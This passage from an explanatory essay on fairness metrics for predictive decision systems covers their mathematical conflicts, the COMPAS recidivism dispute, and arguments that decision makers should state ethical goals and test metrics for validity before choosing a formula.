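# Stating Ethical Goals Before Choosing Fairness Metrics, and Whether Metrics Can Connect Technical and Ethical Debate

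## Fairness metrics and the dispute over which one to use

A fairness metric is a formula that scores how fairly a decision system treats people, using the system's inputs, its decisions and what later happens to the people concerned. Banks, employers and courts use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or release before trial. Researchers in educational testing wrote early versions of these formulas in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists have since proposed dozens more. Many of them conflict mathematically, so a system that passes one test will often fail another. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, argue that whoever adopts a system should state an ethical goal before choosing a formula, and that formal work can then help advance the ethical debate.

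### How a predictive decision system works

A predictive decision system estimates an outcome that is not yet known from facts about a person, then bases a decision on that estimate. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses lending as one of its running examples. The lender has records of past borrowers' jobs, credit histories and loan repayment. A statistical model fitted to those records gives each new applicant a score, which is the estimated probability that they would repay. The lender sets a threshold and lends to everyone who scores above it. A court might instead estimate the probability that a defendant will be arrested again, and use it to decide whether to hold them until trial.

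Before anyone computes a fairness metric, people decide which outcome to predict, whose records to use and which decisions are available. The records also have gaps. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, so its model has little data on the kind of applicant the lender has always refused. Every metric depends on these earlier choices, and most of the formulas contain no term for them.

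### The main metrics in one hiring example

Suppose an employer uses such a system on 200 applicants from two groups, and suppose it later becomes clear who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Hires | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified hires | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified hires | 10 | 4 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property being predicted, here 50% for Group A and 20% for Group B. In the formulas below, D = 1 means that an applicant gets the job, Y = 1 means that the applicant is qualified, and G is the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "given that".

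*Demographic parity* holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The employer hires 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B, so demographic parity fails. This metric is the easiest to compute because it needs no information about who was qualified. That is an advantage where records of qualification are poor, or where the gap in qualification itself results from injustice. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. First, an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, where base rates differ, it rules out even perfect selection, such as hiring exactly the 50 qualified people in Group A and the 20 in Group B.

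Hardt and colleagues proposed two metrics of their own in its place. *Equal opportunity* holds when qualified people receive the favourable decision at the same rate in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Statisticians call this quantity the true positive rate, or TPR. It is 40 out of 50 in Group A and 16 out of 20 in Group B, which is 80% both times, so equal opportunity holds. *Equalised odds* adds a condition about the unqualified, who must also receive the favourable decision at the same rate in each group:

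P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants who get jobs. It is 20% in Group A (10 of 50) and 5% in Group B (4 of 80). Equalised odds therefore fails in Group A's favour, since its unqualified applicants are four times as likely to get jobs as Group B's.

*Predictive parity* starts from the people who got the job. It holds when the same share of them is qualified in each group:

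P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

This share is usually called the positive predictive value, or PPV. It is 40 out of 50 in Group A and 16 out of 20 in Group B, again 80% in both, so predictive parity holds. Mitchell and colleagues complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in the field, and some papers confusingly use "predictive parity" to mean equal true positive rates. A qualified applicant will want to know the true positive rate, which is how likely qualified people in her group are to get the job. An employer will want to know the predictive value, which is the share of new hires who can do the job. Both are 80% here only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

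When a system gives out scores as well as decisions, a further metric becomes available. *Calibration within groups* holds when a score can be read as a probability in each group separately. Among people with a score of 0.8, for instance, 80% should turn out to be qualified in Group A and 80% in Group B:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Suppose the employer's system gave every successful applicant a score of 0.8, every rejected applicant from Group A a score of 0.2 and every rejected applicant from Group B a score of 0.05. Those scores are calibrated, because 10 of the 50 people rejected from Group A were qualified, as were 4 of the 80 rejected from Group B. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that ordinary model training tends to produce calibration without special effort, provided that the data reveal group membership directly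 or indirectly. Requiring calibration for fairness may therefore change little.

All the metrics so far compare groups using only counts or averages like those in the table. Hardt and colleagues call such metrics "oblivious" because they don't depend on what the applicants' features mean or how the system reached its decisions.

*Individual fairness* compares persons instead: people who are similar in the respects that matter for the decision should get similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express this as a condition on every pair of people x and y:

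distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probability of each decision the system could make about person x, and d(x, y) measures how different x and y are with respect to the task. If the left-hand side is measured in the simplest way, two applicants who differ by 0.1 can have chances of getting the job that differ by at most ten percentage points. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining d, because someone has to decide which differences between applicants matter and by how much. Dwork and colleagues call obtaining such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They imagine a regulator or civil rights organisation proposing it and the public debating it. The hiring table cannot show whether individual fairness holds because it does not record how similar any two applicants were.

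Finally, *fairness through unawareness* holds when the system does not explicitly use a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law restricts unequal treatment. If F is the predictor, G is the protected attribute and X stands for all the other features, then F(X, G) = F(X). Most specialists consider this inadequate because other features can stand in for the missing one. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing. Visits to pinterest.com were once slightly more common among American women than men. One visit is not enough to identify a person's sex, but a full browsing history contains many such hints, which together identify it fairly well. Removing the attribute can also do harm when it is legitimately relevant, as it sometimes is in prescribing medicine.

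### Why the metrics conflict

The hiring example satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity but not equalised odds. It could not have satisfied all three with these base rates and an 80% predictive value, as a few lines of algebra show.

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. It contains pN qualified people, and the employer hires TPR × pN of them. These qualified hires make up a share PPV of all hires from the group, so for each qualified hire there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified hires, and dividing by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

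FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The term p/(1 − p) is the ratio of qualified to unqualified applicants. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group B. Predictive parity makes the middle term the same for both groups, and equal opportunity does the same for the last term. Only the ratio of qualified to unqualified applicants differs, and because it is four times as high in Group A, the false positive rate is too.

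The employer could close the gap by hiring twelve more unqualified people from Group B. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 20%, and equalised odds would hold. But only 16 of the 32 hires from Group B would be qualified, so predictive parity would no longer hold.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published this equation in terms of the false negative rate (1 − TPR) and concluded that if base rates differ and predictive parity holds, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The conflict disappears when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Yes-or-no decisions can also avoid it without being perfect. If the employer hired 40 qualified people from Group A, 16 from Group B and nobody unqualified, all three metrics would hold, even though 14 qualified applicants would be rejected. *Classification*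 therefore states the result for systems that make at least some false positive errors.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions, which require that qualified people have the same average score in each group and that unqualified people do too. The balance conditions are the score versions of equal true positive and equal false positive rates. All three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

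If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. So if p is the share of the group that is qualified, y is the average score of the qualified and x is the average score of the unqualified, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the system predicts every outcome perfectly. The calibrated scores in the hiring example don't meet this condition. Qualified applicants have similar averages, 0.68 in Group A and 0.65 in Group B, but unqualified applicants average 0.32 in Group A and about 0.09 in Group B.

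Aiming for approximate fairness does little to avoid the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so a panel of human judges would face the same limits as an algorithm.

Demographic parity also conflicts with other metrics when base rates differ. The share of a group that gets hired is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. Under equalised odds, that share can be the same in both groups only if TPR equals FPR, which means that qualified applicants are no more likely to be hired than unqualified ones. Calibration within groups conflicts with demographic parity in scores, because calibrated scores average to each group's base rate and so cannot have the same distribution in both groups. Some pairs of metrics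 are compatible. The employer could satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity by hiring 16 qualified and 4 unqualified applicants from each group. This would violate equal opportunity, however, because only 32% of Group A's qualified applicants would be hired, compared with 80% of Group B's.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool, then sold by Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing new crimes. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation that called the tool biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 defendants, treating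 a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". These counts yield the following figures.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label, all defendants | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

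Here the predicted outcome is a new arrest, so a false positive is a person who is labeled higher-risk but is not arrested again. Unlike a job offer in hiring, this label is a burden to the person who receives it.

ProPublica based its case on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were labeled higher risk almost twice as often as comparable white defendants, while white defendants who were arrested again were labeled low risk more often than comparable Black defendants. Northpointe responded with the last row, which shows approximate predictive parity because defendants labeled higher risk were arrested again at about the same rate in both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated. Northpointe argued that the unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores were distributed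 differently.

Both sets of figures came from the same counts, and the equation connects them. For black defendants it gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45, and for white defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23. So Northpointe was right that a tool with roughly equal predictive values would show unequal error rates in this population, though that does not make the error rates harmless. In ProPublica's rejoinder, the statistician Andrew Gelman observed that the same system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from a defendant's. A judge learns much the same thing from a "higher risk" label whatever the defendant's race, but among defendants who will not be arrested again, black defendants are about twice as likely to get that label.

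Chouldechova tested some of the ways ProPublica's finding might have been an artefact. Critics had said the cut-off was too low, but the gap in error rates remained at a higher one. Differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

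*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a processing error in the data that inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%; the corrected rate is 36.2%. The error distorts the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica relied. A deeper concern, which Chouldechova herself raises, is that an arrest is an imperfect proxy for a crime. In the national statistics she cites, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught than those in the other, every row of the table that depends on a new arrest may be misleading, including the rows that favour the vendor.

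Kleinberg told ProPublica that he had at first hoped the tool could be repaired. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova reworked the interpretation of the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both races. The share of correct higher-risk predictions then stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so the same label now meant different things for the two groups. By her calculation, keeping predictive values equal while matching false positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to a new arrest, instead of 28%.

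How much any of these gaps matters depends on what a court does with the label. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a higher-risk label brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk label the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties then equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label adds a year in prison, the Broward figures imply about two and a half extra months, on average, for black defendants who would not have been arrested again. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. In that case a higher-risk label is closer to a benefit, and the same difference in false positive rates would mean that black defendants received more help they did not need.

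No theorem settles which of these considerations should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A group of Stanford researchers wrote in The Washington Post (2016) that the COMPAS disagreement centred on "a subtle ethical question" about what it means for an algorithm to be fair. Schwöbel and Remmers argue more generally that formal analysis can establish whether two metrics are consistent, or how easily a computer can optimise them, but cannot supply grounds for preferring one. An employer or a court that faces unequal base rates and imperfect predictions will violate some metric whatever it does, so it needs some other justification for choosing one over another.

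## The case for stating ethical goals before choosing a metric

Schwöbel and Remmers complain that research on algorithmic fairness runs two debates together, one about the formal properties of metrics and one about what is fair. When two metrics conflict, for instance, some researchers look for a technical flaw in one of them, although both may express sound ethical principles. Their argument for separating the debates has five steps:

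1. Formal analysis can establish whether two metrics are consistent with each other and whether a computer can easily optimise them.
2. Neither property makes a metric the right one to use.
3. Whoever chooses a metric therefore relies on ethical grounds, even if nobody has put them into words.
4. Ethical grounds should be open to challenge, and people can challenge them only once someone has stated them.
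5. So decision makers should state their ethical goals, in words that do not depend on any formula.

In the hiring example, algebra shows that equal false positive rates would require twelve more unqualified hires from Group B. Whether the employer should make those hires is an ethical question. Formal results can count against a metric, but only given some prior ethical view. For example, demographic parity permits random hiring in one group, which is an objection only for people who already think that qualified applicants have some claim to the job or that employers are entitled to competent staff.

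Even very accurate prediction would not settle the ethical question. Schwöbel and Remmers take this point from the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson and illustrate it with a bank that lends only to wealthy people. Its decisions would be highly accurate, because wealthy borrowers can repay from other income if an investment fails. But people from poorer families would never get the loan that might let them start a business and become better off.

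Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that computing and publishing every metric does not remove the need to choose. Somebody still has to decide whether the numbers are acceptable, and for that they need to know which numbers matter most in the case at hand. Metcalf (2019), in *Engineering for Fairness*, imagines a team whose product suggests job candidates, and who discover that 70% of its suggestions for management posts are men. The team could leave the results alone, which is arguably fairest to each job seeker. It could also make them match the gender balance of the population, or strongly favour candidates who are not men to make up for past unfairness. All of these options are technically possible, so the team has to decide what it values.

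There is also independent support for the third step, that the choice has ethical grounds whether or not anyone states them. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the technical implementation of group metrics often hides moral choices, such as how to measure what a person gains or loses from a decision. For example, a metric that counts approved loans treats every approval as a benefit, even when the borrower cannot repay the loan.

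### Goal, formalisation and later effects

Schwöbel and Remmers draw two requirements from this argument. Decision makers should state their ethical goals explicitly and independently of the formalisation, the step that turns a goal in words into a formula. They should also judge any intervention by how far it advances those goals, in particular by whether it improves the conditions that produce unequal outcomes between groups.

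The word "independently" matters in the first requirement because an employer whose stated goal is "to achieve demographic parity" has given critics nothing to check the formula against. The second requirement is more contentious because it assumes that the purpose is to improve the position of disadvantaged groups. Schwöbel and Remmers say openly that they want this from the field. A bank that wanted only to apply the same rules to every applicant could state that goal clearly and defend it, but it would have no reason to accept the second requirement as they word it. The five-step argument supports the first requirement without the second.

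To meet both, they propose a procedure with three steps, each of which invites a different question from critics.

| Step | What the decision maker does | What a critic can ask | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | States in moral terms what the intervention should achieve | Do we agree with this goal? | Debate among ethicists and the people with a stake in the decision |
| Formalisation | Finds a formula that approximates the goal | Does the formula capture the goal? | Tests of measurement, such as whether very similar situations get similar scores |
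| Later effects | Models what the intervention will do over time | Does the intervention have the claimed effect? | Data, expert knowledge or a trial |

This layout lets people find out what they disagree about. Someone who rejects a bank's lending policy may dislike its goal, may share the goal but think the formula expresses it poorly, or may accept both but expect the policy to backfire. Data on loan defaults might change the last critic's mind, but probably not the first's.

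Schwöbel and Remmers intend the procedure mainly for decision makers who work over long periods and want to change society, such as governments and public institutions. They think it is less applicable to companies, which often have shorter horizons and other priorities. They also concede that models of later effects are hard to build.

### Why "equality" is too vague a goal

For Schwöbel and Remmers, an ethical goal is more specific than a principle. They want it to refer to the history of discrimination in the place where the system will operate, and to draw on local knowledge of how racism, sexism or class works there. For example, what diversity requires of a team depends on which groups have been missing from it and why. If women are missing partly because they do more of the domestic work, stating this in the goal will direct attention to working conditions as well as to the selection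 of candidates.

The word "equality" does not settle any of this. Two employers could both sincerely commit to equality of opportunity, one meaning that every applicant faces the same criteria (formal equality of opportunity) and the other that people from every background have a real chance of meeting those criteria (substantive equality of opportunity). The first might be content with a careful selection process, while the second might have to pay for training. Similarly, Loi and Christen point out that telling engineers to "avoid discrimination" would not have helped with COMPAS, because equal predictive values and equal error rates both look like ways to do that.

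Buijsman and Veluwenkamp reach a similar view from conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy that studies how to improve concepts. They distinguish a broad concept, such as fairness, from its conceptions, or more specific interpretations. Courts might need a conception of fairness that stresses consistent procedure, and hospitals one that stresses access to care. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would have decision makers first justify the conception, then justify the metric as a measure of it. In practice this is close to what Schwöbel and Remmers ask for, though a conception such as "equitable access to care" is still more general than a goal written for a particular hospital and its patients.

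### Binns on individual and group fairness

Schwöbel and Remmers take their main example of an ethical disagreement mistaken for a technical one from Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020). Many computer scientists treat individual and group fairness as competing and look for the best compromise between them. Binns argues that the principles behind them don't conflict, and only appear to because of unstated moral and empirical assumptions.

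He begins with an employer who uses a model to decide which applicants to interview. The model favours men, so the employer adjusts it until the gap between men and women closes. A man who then doesn't get an interview complains that the employer has invited women with qualifications very similar to his. On the usual view, the employer has satisfied group fairness by violating individual fairness and must now decide how much of each it wants.

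Binns would have the employer first ask why the model favoured men. If it concludes that women in this line of work generally have to overcome more obstacles to acquire the same qualifications, then a man and a woman with identical applications are not alike in the respects that matter, because hers is evidence of greater ability or effort. An individual fairness metric that took this into account would support the decision to invite her, and so would demographic parity. If the employer concludes instead that the gap reflects choices applicants are responsible for, then the man and woman are alike, and an individual metric that compares their applications as they stand supports his complaint. The original gap would also satisfy a suitable group metric, such as calibration within groups. Either way, the employer can find an individual metric and a group metric that agree. The man and the employer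 disagree about the cause of the gap and whether the employer should correct for it.

Binns summarises the pairings roughly as follows.

| Assumption about the gap between groups | Matching individual metric | Matching group metric |
|---|---|---|
| It results from personal choices | Compare people's features as recorded | Calibration within groups |
| It results from unjust social structures | Compare features after adjusting for group | Demographic parity |

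The adjustment can be quite simple. In Binns's example of college admissions, the panel decides that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It then treats an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group who scored 1600. The distance d between them in the formula for individual fairness is zero on this measure, so they should have the same chance of a place. Dwork and colleagues suggested adjustments of this kind when they introduced individual fairness.

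People usually defend individual fairness by appealing to consistency, Aristotle's idea that like cases should be treated alike. They usually defend group fairness by appealing to egalitarianism, and Binns concentrates on a version that objects to disadvantages people suffer through bad luck rather than choice. But consistency alone does not settle which cases are alike. If two students get the same exam score but one took the exam in her second language, an egalitarian might judge her the better student and could build that judgement into the measure of similarity, so that the two principles work together.

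The man might still accept that women on average face more obstacles but doubt that this particular woman did. An average adjustment gives the same credit to a woman who had every advantage as to one who had none. Binns answers that any predictive model generalises in this way. Two people with the same recorded features get the same prediction, however different their lives have been, whether or not the individual metric is adjusted. Someone who thinks justice requires judging each person entirely on their own case therefore has a reason to object to using such models at all, but no special reason to prefer individual metrics. This seems right to me about metrics, but it doesn't make the average adjustment any more accurate for this woman or this man.

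Binns's argument also doesn't remove the mathematical conflict. Demographic parity is still incompatible with comparing applications as they stand, and the employer still has to choose a row of the table. The true cause of a gap may also lie between the rows. Binns accepts that agreeing on the cause is hard, and that people may fairly ask what right the employer or college has to decide it for everyone else.

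### Whether the data reflect true differences

Binns links his two assumptions to a pair of "worldviews" from Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian's *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish the qualities a decision maker wants to judge, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the records used as proxies for them, such as survey answers. Under the worldview they call "what you see is what you get", the records reflect those qualities accurately. Under the other, "we're all equal", groups do not differ in the underlying qualities, so any gap in the records comes from bias in how society produced them. Friedler and colleagues argue that individual fairness is appropriate under the first worldview and group fairness under the second. Binns's adjusted comparisons complicate that pairing, but he agrees that the choice of worldview matters more than the choice between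 individual and group metrics.

Binns's own lending example, however, shows that the two pairs of assumptions differ slightly. A bank finds that women in its records were less likely to repay on time. One reason is that clerks gave men more leeway over deadlines. Another is that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. Both reasons fall under "unjust social structures", but only the first is a fault in the records, and correcting it should improve the bank's predictions. The second may be a real difference in ability to repay, even if its cause is unjust. If the bank ignores it, some women may get loans they cannot afford.

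Worldviews also explain how two people can share a goal and still disagree about the metric. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, start from the goal of avoiding "disparity amplification", which occurs when the gap between groups in a system's decisions is larger than the gap in the quality that really matters. In the hiring example, the groups' hiring rates differed by 30 percentage points. If the records are accurate, the gap in qualification is also 30 points, so there is no amplification. If the groups are actually equally qualified, the same hires amplify the disparity by 30 points. The two sides cannot use the hiring records to settle the disagreement, because they dispute whether the records are accurate.

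Yeom and Tschantz argue that people with this goal should favour demographic parity if they believe the groups are equal, and equalised odds if they trust the records. The case for equalised odds follows from the formula for the share of a group that gets hired, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives:

gap in hiring = (gap in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

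The last term cannot exceed 1, so the gap in hiring cannot exceed the gap in base rates. Predictive parity does not limit the gap this way. The employer could hire 60 people from Group A, 48 of them qualified, and 5 from Group B, 4 of them qualified. Predictive parity would hold at 80%, but the gap in hiring would be 55 points.

Even a shared goal and worldview may not determine a single metric. The employer's original hires violated equalised odds without amplifying the recorded gap, so equalised odds is a safe way to meet this goal but not the only one. Binns associates equal error rates with the view that society has biased the data, whereas Yeom and Tschantz associate them with trust in the data. Yeom and Tschantz have the better argument, since anyone computing an error rate must rely on the records to determine who was qualified. They also doubt that either worldview is often exactly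 true, and propose a range of intermediate ones that vary with how biased the data are.

A decision maker therefore needs to state their assumptions about where the data came from as well as their goal. Schwöbel and Remmers partly address this by asking that goals refer to the local background of discrimination, but their first requirement mentions only goals.

### How often researchers state their goals

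Reviews of published research suggest that technical work often leaves its ethical grounds unstated. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in systems that process language. It found that 16% gave only vague motivations or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a problem of system performance. Papers also did not always address the concerns they stated. Thirty mentioned the unfair allocation of resources or opportunities, such as jobs, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

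More recent reviews describe similar habits. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, examined 189 papers on AI bias from ten years of research and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Of those, 61 offered examples instead, and 94 treated bias purely as a mathematical quantity. Only three papers explicitly followed Blodgett and colleagues' advice in defining bias. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) covers 45 software engineering papers, 19 of which define fairness as a formal, mathematical property.

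Researchers can define bias precisely without giving ethical reasons for their choices. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, found that 75% of 20 papers from 2025 defined bias concretely, but only 45% gave clear ethical reasons for their choices. The sample is small and one person coded it, so the exact percentages mean little. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, report a similar problem in research on systems that generate pictures from written prompts. Some researchers want these systems to show equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, while others want them to match workforce statistics. These targets reflect different ideas of what pictures should do, and Smith and colleagues describe them as "largely undefended", though they give no count.

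The reviews used different questions and covered different fields, so their percentages do not show a trend. They also looked at research papers, whose writers may reasonably leave some choices to whoever adopts the method. A bank or city that used the method might state its goals clearly, but the reviews suggest that it could not rely on the technical literature for the ethical reasoning.

### Whether the goal has to come first

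The five-step argument requires decision makers to state their goals at some point, but not obviously before they look at any metric. A bank could compute several metrics on its past loans, see what satisfying each would cost, and then write down its goal and choose. Critics could still ask whether the goal was good, whether the formula captured it and whether the policy would work. The phrase "independently of the formalisation" sets a condition on the goal's content, which a goal can meet no matter when the bank writes it down.

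The argument that the goal should come first in time also needs a claim about how people behave. Most likely, the claim is that a decision maker who sees the results first will pick a metric its system already passes and then find a goal to match. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe something similar in environmental reporting, where companies that pollute heavily publish the measures on which they look good. For a related reason, Smith and colleagues want researchers who claim to have achieved fairness to fix in advance how large a gap they would accept. The worry about choosing a metric after seeing the results is sensible wherever the decision maker has an interest in passing the test, as a vendor or employer usually does.

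Committing to a goal early has a drawback, though. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that people often discover what they value only by comparing options, and Schwöbel and Remmers revise their own goal about women on company boards after trying to formalise it. A bank could allow for such changes by recording a goal before it sees any results and publishing its reasons whenever it revises that goal. Critics could then judge whether the bank had learned something or had only switched to a goal that was easier to meet.

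## Metrics as translations of ethical principles

After stating its goal, a decision maker still needs a formula, and someone has to judge whether the formula expresses that goal. Some researchers use tests from the social sciences, where people have long had to measure things they cannot see. Others break each metric down into a few moral choices. If that works, a decision maker can build a metric from a goal step by step, and a critic can work out the moral claim behind an existing metric.

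### Disputes about meaning and disputes about measurement

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the procedure people use to measure it. In one of their examples, models in American health care select patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. The construct is how much care a patient needs, but many of the models predict how much the patient's care will cost. Cost also depends on access to care. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs in the past, and only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black.

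Fairness is a construct too, and Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. Two employers might both want qualified applicants to have equal chances, but disagree about whether to judge qualification by academic degrees or by first-year job performance. This is a disagreement about measurement, and evidence on how well degrees predict performance could help resolve it. If one employer thinks only qualified applicants have a claim to the job and the other thinks all applicants do, they disagree about values, and better measurement will not settle the disagreement.

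Jacobs and Wallach regard the COMPAS dispute over predictive parity and equal error rates as a disagreement about values. They object to debating it in mathematical terms because that leaves the people most affected by the system least able to take part. They say the same about individual and group fairness, which they consider conflicting understandings of fairness. Binns denies that the principles underlying the two conflict, but he also thinks the real disagreement lies outside the mathematics.

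The two kinds of dispute sometimes overlap, and Jacobs and Wallach accept that measurement also involves values. If one group has had less access to universities, judging qualification by degrees is partly a decision about whether that lack of access should count against applicants.

### Testing a fairness metric for reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model that scored a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

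Fairness metrics can be just as unstable when groups are small. The hiring example had 50 qualified applicants in Group A and only 20 in Group B. Suppose that every qualified applicant really has an 80% chance of a job. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is then

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.11

so in about one year out of three, chance alone would produce a gap of more than ten percentage points. An employer could pass a test of equal opportunity one year and fail it the next without having changed anything.

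Validity concerns whether a measure captures what people intend it to capture. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity and stress that each is a matter of degree. They illustrate most of these kinds with measures of things other than fairness, such as teaching quality. The table below applies them to the equal opportunity metric, for an employer whose goal is for people from every background to have a real chance of getting the job.

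| Kind of validity | Question | Example for the equal opportunity metric |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | An employer notorious for ignoring Group B's applications should not score well |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct? | It covers only people who are already qualified, so it leaves out access to training |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | Employers that score well should also treat matched test applications alike |
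| Discriminant | Does it pick up unrelated things? | The gap should not change just because more people from one group applied |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it does not use? | Employers with large gaps should lose more discrimination cases |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | The gap should shrink when the employer drops an irrelevant test that held back Group B |
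| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | An employer might pass by narrowing its definition of "qualified" |

Content validity is the biggest problem here. The philosopher Richard Arneson sets out four understandings of equal opportunity, and Jacobs and Wallach think formulas requiring equal rates could express at most one or two of them.

Assessing validity also requires first saying what the construct is. The equation linking the metrics shows that a group's false positive rate depends partly on its base rate. If the construct is bias introduced by the tool, this dependence is a failure of discriminant validity, because the gap in the COMPAS figures partly reflects different arrest rates. But if the construct is the burden on people who will not be arrested again, the false positive rate measures what it should. Similarly, the disagreement between predictive parity and equal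 error rates would count against their convergent validity only if both were supposed to measure the same thing. Agreement can also mislead, because risk tools that all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will tend to agree with one another while sharing the same error.

In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) emphasizes consequential validity. Calling a system "fair" under a narrow definition can deepen inequality, because the label makes unequal results look acceptable. She relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

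### Fairness in generated pictures

The same distinctions apply to generative models, which produce text or images instead of decisions about applicants. Smith and colleagues found two targets in work on text-to-image systems: equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and a match with workforce statistics. These targets are different constructs. Counting people in the images can show how far a system is from either target, but not which target is right.

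A researcher who chooses equal numbers then has a reliability problem, because the same prompt gives different pictures each time. Even if a system is equally likely to draw a man or a woman, a sample of ten pictures will contain seven or more of one sex about a third of the time. A study with few pictures per prompt could therefore find a strong bias where there is none.

Validity is also a problem. Jacobs and Wallach prefer that people report their own race or gender, because guessing it from other data is error-prone and can do harm. People in generated pictures can't report anything, so a human rater or another model has to classify them by appearance. The measured share of women then depends partly on the assumptions about what women look like that go into that classification.

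### The four choices behind a group metric

Measurement theory supplies tests for a metric but no procedure for building one. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer such a procedure. They think of a decision system as a way of distributing benefits and harms, and break the design of a group metric into four choices:

1. *Benefit.* How much does a person gain or lose from each combination of decision and outcome?
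2. *Groups.* Which groups should the metric compare?
3. *Equal claims.* Which people within those groups have the same moral claim to the benefit? The answer might depend on need, merit or effort.
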